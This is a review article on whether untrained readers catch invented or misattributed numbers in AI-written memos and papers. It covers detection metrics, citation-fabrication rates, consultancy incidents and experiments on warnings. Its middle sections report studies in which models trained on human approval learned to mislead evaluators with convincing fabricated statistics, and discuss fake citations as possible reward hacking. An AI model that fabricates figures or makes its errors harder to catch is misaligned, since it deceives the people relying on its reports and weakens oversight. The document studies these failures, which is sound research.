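# Can lay reviewers detect fabricated numbers in AI-written analyses?

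## What a fabricated number is and how its detection is measured

AI chatbots and agents now write business memos, policy reports and scientific papers. These documents usually base their arguments on figures such as rates, costs, averages and percentage changes. Some of these figures come from no measurement or calculation, and others are real but describe something other than what the document says they do. The readers are often managers, officials or members of the public with no training in the subject. No known experiment has planted invented input figures in a complete AI-written analysis and counted how many of them untrained readers find. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as checking references, summaries or single answers. Researchers studying these tasks use terms inconsistently, so this section starts with definitions.

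### A correct sum with nothing under it

Suppose an AI system writes a memo for a clinic that handles 12,000 appointments a year. The memo recommends automatic appointment reminders and estimates what they would save:

12,000 appointments × 18% missed × 31% fewer misses × $150 per missed visit = $100,440 a year

It adds that 25 patients rated their satisfaction in whole numbers, with a mean of 3.47.

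Only the 12,000 in the memo comes from the clinic's own records, but the multiplication is right. Patients would miss 2,160 visits, reminders would prevent about 670 of those, and at $150 each the total is $100,440. Anyone who checks the memo with a calculator will therefore be reassured.

| Figure in the memo | What lies behind it | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 18% of appointments missed | A real rate, from another clinic | Misattributed number |
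| 31% fewer missed visits | A study that does not exist | Fabricated number, with a fabricated citation |
| $150 per missed visit | No basis given | Unsupported parameter |
| Mean rating of 3.47 | 25 whole-number ratings, which cannot average 3.47 | Unsupported number of unknown origin |

An unsupported number is any figure that does not follow from its stated or implied basis, and all four figures in the table qualify. A fabricated number is one that did not come from any source, dataset or calculation. A misattributed number is a real figure that the document reports for the wrong quantity, group, experiment or source. An unsupported parameter is an input to a calculation, such as a cost or a rate, that is given without any basis. The $100,440 follows from its inputs, so it should not be counted as a fifth error, but it is only as reliable as they are. If the clinic's own no-show rate is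 9%, the saving halves to $50,220, which still depends on the 31% and the $150.

A number's provenance is the record of its source, its data and the calculation that produced it. The $150 has no provenance, and the 18% traces back to the wrong clinic. A consistency test checks whether reported figures can all be true together, without access to the underlying data. It catches the 3.47 but can't show whether the AI system invented the mean, miscalculated it or took it from a larger survey.

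*Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) sorts wrong numbers into similar categories under other names. The researchers had two 2023 models, Claude 2 and GPT-4, summarize company annual reports, then checked the numbers in a sample of the summaries by hand. They separated fabricated numbers, which had no counterpart in the report, from arithmetic errors, rounding errors and context mismatch, such as when 75 million in profit becomes 75 million in debt. Context mismatch is the same as misattribution. Arithmetic and rounding errors are also unsupported numbers, since the stated basis does not yield them.

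Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, could trace numbers further back because they had the working files of AI research agents, systems that run experiments and write up the results. Human annotators tried to trace 256 numerical claims in the agents' papers to the agents' own output. One paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a sensor encoder. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, and the annotators labeled the claim "wrong source". Someone who only searched the files for the number would have missed the error.

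The annotators also labeled values that appeared nowhere "not found". Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not treat this label as proof of fabrication, because an agent may compute a value and never save it. A claim that their automatic checker could not certify is not necessarily fabricated either, since the annotators judged 57% of such claims traceable in one sample and 72% in another. Likewise, the $150 in the clinic memo may be the finance office's standard figure, and the AI system may have left out the reference. A reviewer is right to flag the number because the memo does not support it, but calling it fabricated requires more evidence about where it came from.

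### When a citation counts as fabricated

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist, but references can also be wrong in other ways. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, rank these problems by how hard they are to detect. Searching a publication index usually exposes a work that does not exist. Detecting a reference that mixes real and invented details requires checking the authors, year and venue separately. If the work is real and every detail is correct, someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the claim.

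Studies put the boundary of "fabricated" at different points in this range. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because the reference then identifies a work that does not exist. *CiteAudit* (2026) classes a wrong venue or year as a hallucination. The choice of definition can change the totals substantially. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references in the computing-education literature were explained by mismatched details, valid variants or ordinary slips, and that 30 contained fabricated information.

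Naboulsi's rule fits the definition above. So does counting two related categories separately: "misgrounded" references, which cite real works that do not support the claim, and references that nobody could confirm or rule out. Database lookups left 35% of the 40,840 citations in Naboulsi's experiments unverifiable, and the lookups agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample.

### Who counts as a lay reviewer

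A lay reviewer is someone who must judge an analysis without training in its subject or in statistics. For the memo, this could be the clinic's office manager, who has never read a study of appointment reminders but may well know how many patients miss appointments, and so could catch the 18% from memory.

Participants in experiments rarely have that kind of local knowledge. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers (people paid to do short online tasks), and in 45% of the studies the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Crowd workers also have no stake in the answer. They are a reasonable substitute for readers unfamiliar with the subject, but a poorer one for an office manager who has to defend a budget.

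### Hits, false alarms and d'

To score a reviewer, an experimenter has to know which numbers are wrong. Experimenters therefore usually insert mistakes, called planted errors, and count how many the reviewer detects. The hit rate depends both on the reviewer and on how hard the experimenter makes the errors to detect. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers and ran AI reviewers over them. The first errors were so basic that the models' scores hit the ceiling, and Litvak had to devise subtler ones.

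The hit rate is the share of unsupported numbers that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound numbers that the reviewer flags. Suppose a report contains 100 numbers, 20 of them unsupported, and a reviewer flags 12 of those 20 and 16 of the 80 sound ones. The hit rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 16/80, or 20%.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of this performance. The reviewer judged 12 unsupported and 64 sound numbers correctly, for an accuracy of 76%, but someone who accepted every number without reading the report would score 80%.

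Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgments from uncertain evidence, offers a better measure. Imagine that each number in the report arouses some degree of suspicion. Unsupported numbers arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The discrimination index d' (read "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

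d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 20% becomes −0.84. The reviewer's d' is 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1. A d' of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell unsupported numbers from sound ones. The simplest form of the theory assumes that the reviewer's levels of suspicion follow bell curves of equal width for both groups of numbers, which may not be true in practice.

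What d' adds becomes clear when the threshold moves and the reviewer's discernment stays put.

| Reviewer | Unsupported numbers flagged (of 20) | Sound numbers flagged (of 80) | d' | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to flag | 6 | 4 | 1.1 | 82% |
| The reviewer above | 12 | 16 | 1.1 | 76% |
| Quick to flag | 18 | 46 | 1.1 | 52% |

All three reviewers in the table are equally good at telling fabricated figures from sound ones. The reviewer with the highest accuracy found the fewest fabricated figures, while the one with the highest hit rate also flagged more than half of the sound figures, which the author would then have to defend. A warning label that makes readers warier can lead them to flag more figures without improving their judgment. If a study reports only hits, the label will appear to have worked.

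Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this framework for human oversight of AI in general. It separates sensitivity (how well people detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report them). *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies the framework to a task similar to number checking. In two online experiments, participants validated information that an AI system had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the design of the display both affected how well they detected errors.

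Many studies count the errors caught but not the false alarms. In Litvak's benchmark, the system that caught the most planted errors, 71 of 100, made 512 comments on the ten papers, while the system that caught the fewest, 30, made 125. Litvak did not check how many of the comments were wrong, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is due to better discernment and how much to making more comments.

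Other studies report precision, the share of flags that are right. Precision depends partly on how many of the numbers are unsupported, so it is not the complement of the false-alarm rate, though the two are easily confused. The reviewer with the 20% false-alarm rate raised 28 flags, of which 12 were right, for a precision of 43%. If only 5 of the 100 numbers had been unsupported, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given 3 correct flags out of 22, for a precision of 14%. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both detection rate and precision for an AI checker of published AI papers. The checker found 60% of 90 injected mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 83% of the mistakes it flagged in a separate set of papers.

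A reviewer can also flag a fabricated number by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models rather than people, separately counts "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer names the actual fault. An office manager who marks the 18% because it "looks high" scores a hit, but would have to say that the rate belongs to another clinic to score a right-reason hit and show the author what to correct.

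### Finding one error and finding all of them

A reviewer needs to confirm only one fabrication to send a document back, but has to find every error to repair it, so the same hit rate gives very different chances of success at the two tasks. Suppose an analysis contains five errors and a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each, independently of the others. The reviewer has about a 99% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.4⁵) and about an 8% chance of catching all five (0.6⁵).

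That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that detections are independent. If six reviewers in ten checked every figure and the other four checked none, the average hit rate would still be 60%, but the chance of finding at least one error and the chance of finding all of them would both be 60% too. If three of the errors were obvious and two were invisible, the average would again be 60%, but every reviewer would find at least one error and none would find all five.

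Litvak's results look more like the last case. Eleven AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. If the systems had missed errors independently, their individual scores imply that fewer than one in a hundred would have escaped all of them. The seven errors that all the systems missed were omissions, passages that Litvak had deleted from the paper. The $150 in the clinic memo is the same type of fault, because nothing on the page is visibly wrong but a reason is missing. These results don't show whether people overlook such gaps as readily as the systems did, but if they do, a single average hit rate would hide it.

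### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Testing whether lay reviewers can detect fabricated numbers requires counting the errors they find, but relatively few experiments with lay people record this. More often, they record the quality of the final decision. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported decision accuracy and 13 reported overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong.

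A manager can make the right decision without noticing any of a memo's errors. Suppose reminders actually save about $50,000 and the reminder service costs $30,000 a year. A manager who believes the entire memo will buy the service and come out ahead. If the service costs $70,000, the same manager will buy it and lose money, having missed the same errors. Measuring overreliance presents a related problem. A manager who had always assumed an 18% no-show rate would accept the memo's figure, but the memo would not have caused the mistake. Most of the reviewed experiments deal with this by asking participants for a decision before they see the AI's advice and again afterward.

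A third kind of outcome is participants' ratings of how accurate an analysis seems, how much they trust it or how confident they feel. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people relied on the AI appropriately, since a person can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. An interface that lowers average trust may have helped readers spot bad numbers, or it may have made them trust all numbers less.

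Another measure is time taken, which is easy to record but ambiguous without a count of errors. A manager who returns the memo after two minutes may have accepted all of it, or may have searched for the cited study, failed to find it and stopped there.

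## How AI-written analyses come to contain unsupported numbers

The clinic memo cited a nonexistent study for its figure of a 31% reduction in missed visits. An AI system can produce such a figure without intending to deceive, because it generates false statistics by the same process as true ones.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose a memo has reached the words "Automatic reminders reduce missed appointments by". Sentences like this usually continue with a percentage in the model's training text, so percentages receive most of the probability. If one well-known result appeared many times in that text,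 the software will probably pick its value. Otherwise the probability spreads over many plausible values and the software picks one, such as 31%, which produces a sentence that looks the same as one containing the well-known result.

The 31% now influences what the model writes next. Reports often cite a source for a statistic, so the model adds a surname common in the field, a recent year and the name of a real journal. Each piece fits the text before it, and the model doesn't have to look anything up to produce it.

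*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports errors that fit this account. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. Typically the first author was correct and the coauthors were invented. One probable reason is that other papers cite a work as "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears beside it far more often than the coauthors' names.

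A model could also write that it has no figure or reference. Kalai and colleagues (2025), whose argument Naboulsi summarizes, hold that standard training and testing discourage this. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while answering "I don't know" scores zero. Only two of the 26 models in the biomedical test declined more than 3% of requests: Claude Opus 4.8 (52%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (15%).

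### How often models invent references

Researchers have counted invented references more often than invented figures because they can look up references in a publication index, but no index lists figures such as clinics' no-show rates. The results depend heavily on the task. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models to list references on topics in four fields. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked web links from systems that could search the internet.

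| Study | Task | What counted as fabricated | Rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Supply one missing biomedical reference, without search | A title absent from four indexes | 10.2% to 98.4% |
| Naser | List references on a topic | No close match in three databases | 11.4% to 56.8% |
| Rao and colleagues | Answer research questions, with search | A dead link with no copy in a web archive | 3.0% to 13.3% |

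Claude Opus 4.8 had the 10.2% fabrication rate, largely because it often refused to give a reference. Of the references it did give, 21% were fabricated. The 98.4% rate was for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Across the five tested models released in 2026, the latest in May, 35% of responses were fabricated and 32% were correct in every detail.

Those figures do not show that models have become worse. In an early study that Naser describes, Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of the references in short literature reviews by GPT-3.5 were fabricated, and 18% of those by GPT-4. A model writing a review can cite the works it reproduces best, while the biomedical test required a reference for one particular passage. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself fabricated and had appeared in the published literature, so there may have been no obvious real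 paper to name.

Newer models were not always better within Naser's single task either. GPT-5-mini fabricated 11% of its references, compared with 45% for the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated 57%, compared with 49% for Haiku 3.5. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a model with web search rechecked 75 of the references classed as fabricated and found that 8 were real.

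Whether models fabricate references also depends on the prompt. When Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, none of the ten models gave a formal citation. All ten fabricated more often when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones, which is consistent with models best reproducing what their training text repeated most. Readers may also see more fake references because newer models cite more. In *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), models from 2026 gave far more references than their 2025 predecessors when answering mathematics questions offline. The number of fake references per response rose in all four pairs of models, even where the share of fakes did not. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that developers now train models to use search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models keep citing when they don't have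 those tools.

Search lowers the rate but does not eliminate the problem. Rao and colleagues tested eight ordinary models with search, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, and found that they invented 4.8% of their links. Two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invented 10.7%. Google's agent gave 113 links per question and fabricated 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's gave 41 and fabricated one or two. Rao and colleagues suspect that some agents combine patterns from the addresses they retrieve into new ones, but could not inspect the systems to check. They regard their rates as lower bounds, although their method would also count a real page as invented if it had disappeared before the archive copied it.

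### Invented studies in a government report

Fabricated references have reached documents that governments paid for. In November 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described a report on the shortage of nurses and doctors that the consultancy Deloitte had written for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The report cited several nonexistent studies and attributed them to real researchers. An official who searched for one of those names would have found a real scholar, and could easily have taken that as confirmation that the study existed.

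Journalists at The Independent, a news outlet in the province, had investigated the report. Brake (2026) later reported in *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* that the report had cost $1.6 million and that, according to internal emails, Deloitte had helped write the government's response to the investigation.

In October 2026, Western Australia sought a refund from Deloitte for an AI-aided report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such cases become public because someone checked, and references and sums are relatively easy to check. An invented cost used in correct arithmetic, like the memo's $150 per missed visit, is less likely to make the news, so press reports are a poor guide to which errors are most common.

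### Real results in the wrong place

An AI agent that has run its own experiments has less need to invent numbers, but it has many more to mix up. If it compares two methods on five datasets, repeats each run three times and records four measures of performance, it has 120 results, before counting averages, standard deviations, settings and timing records. Many of the values are close together, and they are stored in files under terse labels. When the agent writes its paper, it has to put the right value into each sentence, and a value from a neighboring run would read just as well.

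Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often AI-written analyses contain unsupported numbers. Their annotators tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 published studies in the physical and computational sciences.

The annotators set aside 45 numbers as settings or extraction errors and traced 158 of the rest to the right result, which left 53 unsupported. Of these, 47 were misattributed, meaning the value was in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. The other 6 had no support in the files. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved. After correction for this oversampling, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

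| What the agent's paper reported | What the value was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the baseline method |
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit | A step's running time of 1.57 seconds |

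The split depends on the judgment of two annotators, both members of the research team. After the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules, the two agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they had both labeled. When the first annotator relabeled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all to "wrong source", so the study may have undercounted misattribution.

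The benchmark's own AI judge recorded a similar pattern. Submissions failed 52% of its checks on whether the paper matched the agent's code, but only 1% of its checks for results written directly into the code. In one typical failure, a paper described 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. The overall failure rate is less certain than this pattern, because the official judge passed 6 of 30 submissions on integrity, while a second judge, built on another company's model, passed 12 of the same 30.

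Such agents resemble an analyst who has the company's sales data and must report on it. The benchmark gives good reason to expect real figures with the wrong labels in such reports. The clinic memo differs because its author needed a no-show rate, a cost and an effect size from outside sources and had no results files to draw on. A model writing it from memory would have had more occasion to fabricate numbers.

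The study also left out much of what a business report contains. Alfaqeeh and colleagues considered only numbers with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, so they would have skipped the $150. They would also have excluded any number the agent had chosen as a setting, and with it many unsupported parameters. The four-in-five figure is therefore evidence about reported results, and a manager cannot use it to judge how many of a memo's assumptions are invented.

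### What happens when training rewards approval

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted ratings. This training discourages errors that raters notice, but it reinforces errors they miss in answers they like.

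Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They applied it to two small models that are now several generations old. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. For the questions, they tried two reward signals, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they imitated a hasty human check by rewarding any program that passed two simple tests.

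The researchers then recruited 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers. Each had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

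| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. In the first row, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%, and their overall error rate was 58.5%, worse than random guessing. Carelessness does not explain the change, because evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs afterward.

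In one example, the model trained with RLHF defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated quotations that put dollar values on the benefit to national economies. The evaluator agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The model also fabricated evidence before RLHF, but its fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and RLHF made them more convincing.

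Wen and colleagues also rewarded the models for being correct instead of for seeming correct. Accuracy improved, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than further training in general. However, the study's main measures do not include how often evaluators rejected correct outputs, so it is hard to say how much RLHF made wrong answers resemble right ones and how much it made all answers sound better.

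### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

If raters' approval shapes what a model writes, it might also explain why models invent references, since raters may prefer an answer with sources and seldom look the sources up. A model that learned to supply fake sources would be reward hacking, meaning scoring well on a measure that stands in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Naboulsi tested this idea and registered the predictions before querying any model.

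The main experiment used three families of openly available models, each saved at four stages of training. The first was the base model, trained only to predict text. The second was also trained to imitate example answers, the third was then trained on preferences between answers, and the fourth was the released model. All twelve versions answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. Some questions concerned well-known works, some concerned obscure ones, and others had no correct citation.

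On the questions about obscure works, an estimated 4.8% of base models' answers contained a fabricated citation, compared with 56.7% of released models' answers. Part of this gap exists because base models seldom cite anything. In one model family, 5% of the base model's answers contained a citation, while 76% of the final model's did.

Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where fabrication should be most tempting because a real source exists but is hard to reproduce. The difference between obscure and other works was too small to distinguish from chance, though the experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had specified. A second analysis included three more models, which raised that chance to 83%. It again found no such effect, and its estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

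Changing the prompt had a much clearer effect. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the fabrication rate in models trained beyond the base stage rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it only to about 45%. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

Naboulsi also trained a simple automatic judge using only surface features of the citations, without information about whether they were real. It scored the released model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time. This difference almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the judge was rewarding quantity. A poorly designed reward could therefore encourage fabrication, but this result does not show that one actually did.

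Naboulsi acknowledges a simpler explanation for the results. Later training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model that complies with a request for sources it cannot reproduce will make them up. Most of the increase had already appeared in models trained only to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences, so rewards for human approval cannot have directly caused that part of it.

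Other evidence also suggests that ordinary error is the main source of fake references. In the biomedical test, for each developer with models of several sizes, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references, as one would expect if the problem is limited recall. Naser cites work by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less widely known disorders. Both patterns could occur without a model having learned that fabrication is rewarded, though approval may still make the problem worse. To settle the question, researchers would need to change the reward during training, as Wen and colleagues did for answers and programs, and include the leading commercial models, which Naboulsi did not test.

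### Will the remaining errors be harder to see?

Training a model on reviewers' approval could make its errors harder to find even if it reduced their number. Suppose a set of reports contains 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 50 of the 100. If training eliminated exactly the errors they caught, new reports would contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, and the same reviewers would find about 9 of the 50. The number of undetected errors would fall from 50 to 41, but the share of errors that reviewers caught would also fall, from 50% to 18%.

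In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this selection effect part of a broader argument. They expect that if AI agents took over research on making AI systems safe, the errors would be systematically harder to spot than those in human research, even if the agents were not trying to sabotage it. Besides the pressure of human approval, they point to mistakes unlike those people make and future arguments that people may be unable to follow. Agents can also produce more work than reviewers have time to read closely.

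Bowkis and colleagues support their forecast with examples, but not with an experiment comparing how well reviewers catch human and AI errors. They accept that many errors in current AI research are still relatively easy to catch. They are most concerned about judgments with no clear test of correctness, such as whether an experiment provides any evidence about a future AI system. Many numbers in a business report are easier to check if someone has the source; for example, the clinic can count its own missed appointments.

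Wen and colleagues' results support the point about approval, at least for small models and hurried evaluators. The evidence on unfamiliar mistakes is more mixed. Several of the misattributions that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found are mistakes people also make. A tired researcher might well copy a standard deviation in place of a mean, but few people would report a running time of 1.57 seconds as the overhead of a quantum circuit. A reader with only the finished paper would have trouble spotting either mistake, because both produce an ordinary-looking number in a sensible sentence.

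## How well lay readers detect unsupported numbers without help

The closest known test of whether lay readers notice an unsupported number without help is the first experiment in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed a misattributed number to ordinary people who had a simple choice to make.

### The wrong cargo space

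In spring 2023, the researchers recruited 90 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for short paid tasks, and asked them to imagine running an urban delivery service. In each of five tasks, participants chose between two SUVs. The right choice was the one with more cargo space for its length, with the rear seats folded down. Some participants looked up the measurements with an ordinary search engine. Others used an AI search tool that answered in prose and was built on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old.

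The first four tasks compared popular cars, on which the AI tool was generally reliable. The fifth included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to report the cargo space with the seats up as the space with the seats down. This error was enough to reverse the comparison. For example, suppose an SUV is 190 inches long and holds 90 cubic feet with the seats down but 45 with them up. Its correct ratio of cargo space to length is 0.47, higher than a rival's 0.35. With the wrong cargo figure, its ratio drops to 0.24, below the rival's.

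The two groups did about equally well on the four easy tasks, with 95% of choices correct among those using the AI tool and 92% among those using ordinary search. On the fifth task, 47% of the AI tool's users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

Whether participants chose correctly depended entirely on what the tool had told them, so the 47% is not a hit rate.

| Queries on the last task | Participants | Got a right answer and chose correctly | Got a wrong answer and chose wrongly |
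|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Two | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 24 | 27 |

All 27 people who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and none of them rephrased the question or asked again about either car's measurements. The detection rate was therefore zero out of 27. The 93% is weak evidence about detection, since the people using ordinary search were reading web pages and not GPT-3.5's answers. They might have missed the same error if they had seen it.

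Most of the 23 people who failed after a single query had pasted the task's question into the search box. That required the model to supply four measurements, work out two ratios and name a winner in one response, and the wrong figure was more likely to appear in answers to such complex requests. The seven who succeeded with one query had tended to put the question in their own words. The 11 who made at least four queries received only accurate answers. Nothing suggests that they were more suspicious than anyone else, and they may have avoided the error simply because they asked for less at a time.

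Ordinary search also shows several sources together, so a reader can see when they disagree. Someone with a single AI answer has nothing to compare it with unless they ask again, and the AI tool's users had little reason to. The tool had just helped them with four tasks, and they spent about 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 for people using ordinary search. Although more than half of the AI tool's users had just received a wrong answer, they afterward rated its results as reliable as the search users rated theirs, mostly 4 or 5 out of 5.

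The 4Runner error came from GPT-3.5, an older model, and current AI search tools commonly link to their sources. The experiment also covered only one error, in an answer of a few lines. But the task was easier than reviewing a memo, because participants knew exactly which quantity they needed, the instructions defined it, and they could have checked it with one more query. When the researchers colored doubtful figures red in a second experiment, more people asked again, so participants in the first experiment probably could have checked but saw no need to.

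### Asking people to judge accuracy

The people comparing SUVs were making a decision, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, by contrast, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 US adults from the research site Prolific to rate the accuracy of AI-written answers to 18 questions, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). They studied false statements in general and did not report results for numbers separately.

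GPT-3.5 wrote one genuine answer and two false ones to each question. The researchers confirmed the genuine answer against other sources, and got the false ones by telling the model that it was playing a game. A "minor hallucination" added a subtle fabrication to the genuine answer, and a "major hallucination" added an obvious one. For a question about what color the sun appears from space, the genuine answer was white, which is correct. The color was pale violet in the minor hallucination and brilliant neon green in the major one, which also described a secret of the world's space agencies.

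With every answer, half the participants saw a warning that responses might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. The warning was modeled on the one ChatGPT showed at the time.

| Answer | Mean rating, without → with warning | Share of false answers detected, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 → 4.00 | (none false) |
| Minor hallucination | 3.29 → 3.13 | 25% → 32% |
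| Major hallucination | 2.56 → 2.30 | 48% → 57% |

Without a warning, participants detected a quarter of the subtle fabrications and about half of those designed to be noticeable. Nahar and colleagues describe this as at or below chance, but participants were not guessing, since on average they rated subtle fabrications about 0.7 points lower than genuine answers. Many seem to have had some doubt without being ready to call the answer false. The distinction matters when someone reviews a business report, because the author won't hear about doubts the reviewer doesn't raise.

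The warning lowered the ratings of both types of false answer and did not change those of genuine answers. People seem to have become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious, though the improvement was small. Even with the warning, people missed about two-thirds of the subtle fabrications. They also "liked" and shared false answers as often as people who had seen no warning.

Participants recognized 72% of the genuine answers as genuine. The other 28% may include answers they placed in the middle of the scale, so it can't be treated as a false-alarm rate. The fabrications were also produced deliberately for the study, and a model's spontaneous errors could be easier or harder to notice. An invented cost in a memo is probably closer to the pale violet sun example than to the neon green one, but it may be harder to detect because readers may not know even roughly what the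 cost should be, as they do with the sun's color.

### Does a general warning help elsewhere?

Other experiments give less reason to rely on warnings. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people using AI systems for tasks such as choosing a product or making a diagnosis. General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organization to introduce, but in this review they had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment it describes, by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as readily with a notice that it can make mistakes as without one.

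In the two experiments in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a total of 1,223 participants read a misleading article written by AI. Warning participants beforehand that AI was unreliable reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either, but correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence. These experiments also tested false statements in general, rather than fabricated numbers specifically.

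The difference from Nahar's result may come from the task. Participants in that experiment rated the accuracy of short answers one at a time, with the warning always in view, so they could act on it immediately. A manager reading a memo, however, is thinking about whether to buy the reminder service. A general warning doesn't indicate which of the memo's figures to doubt, and most managers don't have time to check them all.

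In a Boston University experiment described in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for related tasks. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. On the mathematics problems, the warning had no significant effect, and few students checked the answers.

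Some students told the researchers that they already trusted AI's mathematical ability, and some said they checked less because of the time limit, which was meant to imitate a workplace deadline. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the message "wasn't ignored exactly" but that competing pressures and trust in AI on certain tasks outweighed it. The results show whether people checked, which is weaker evidence of detection than whether they found an error.

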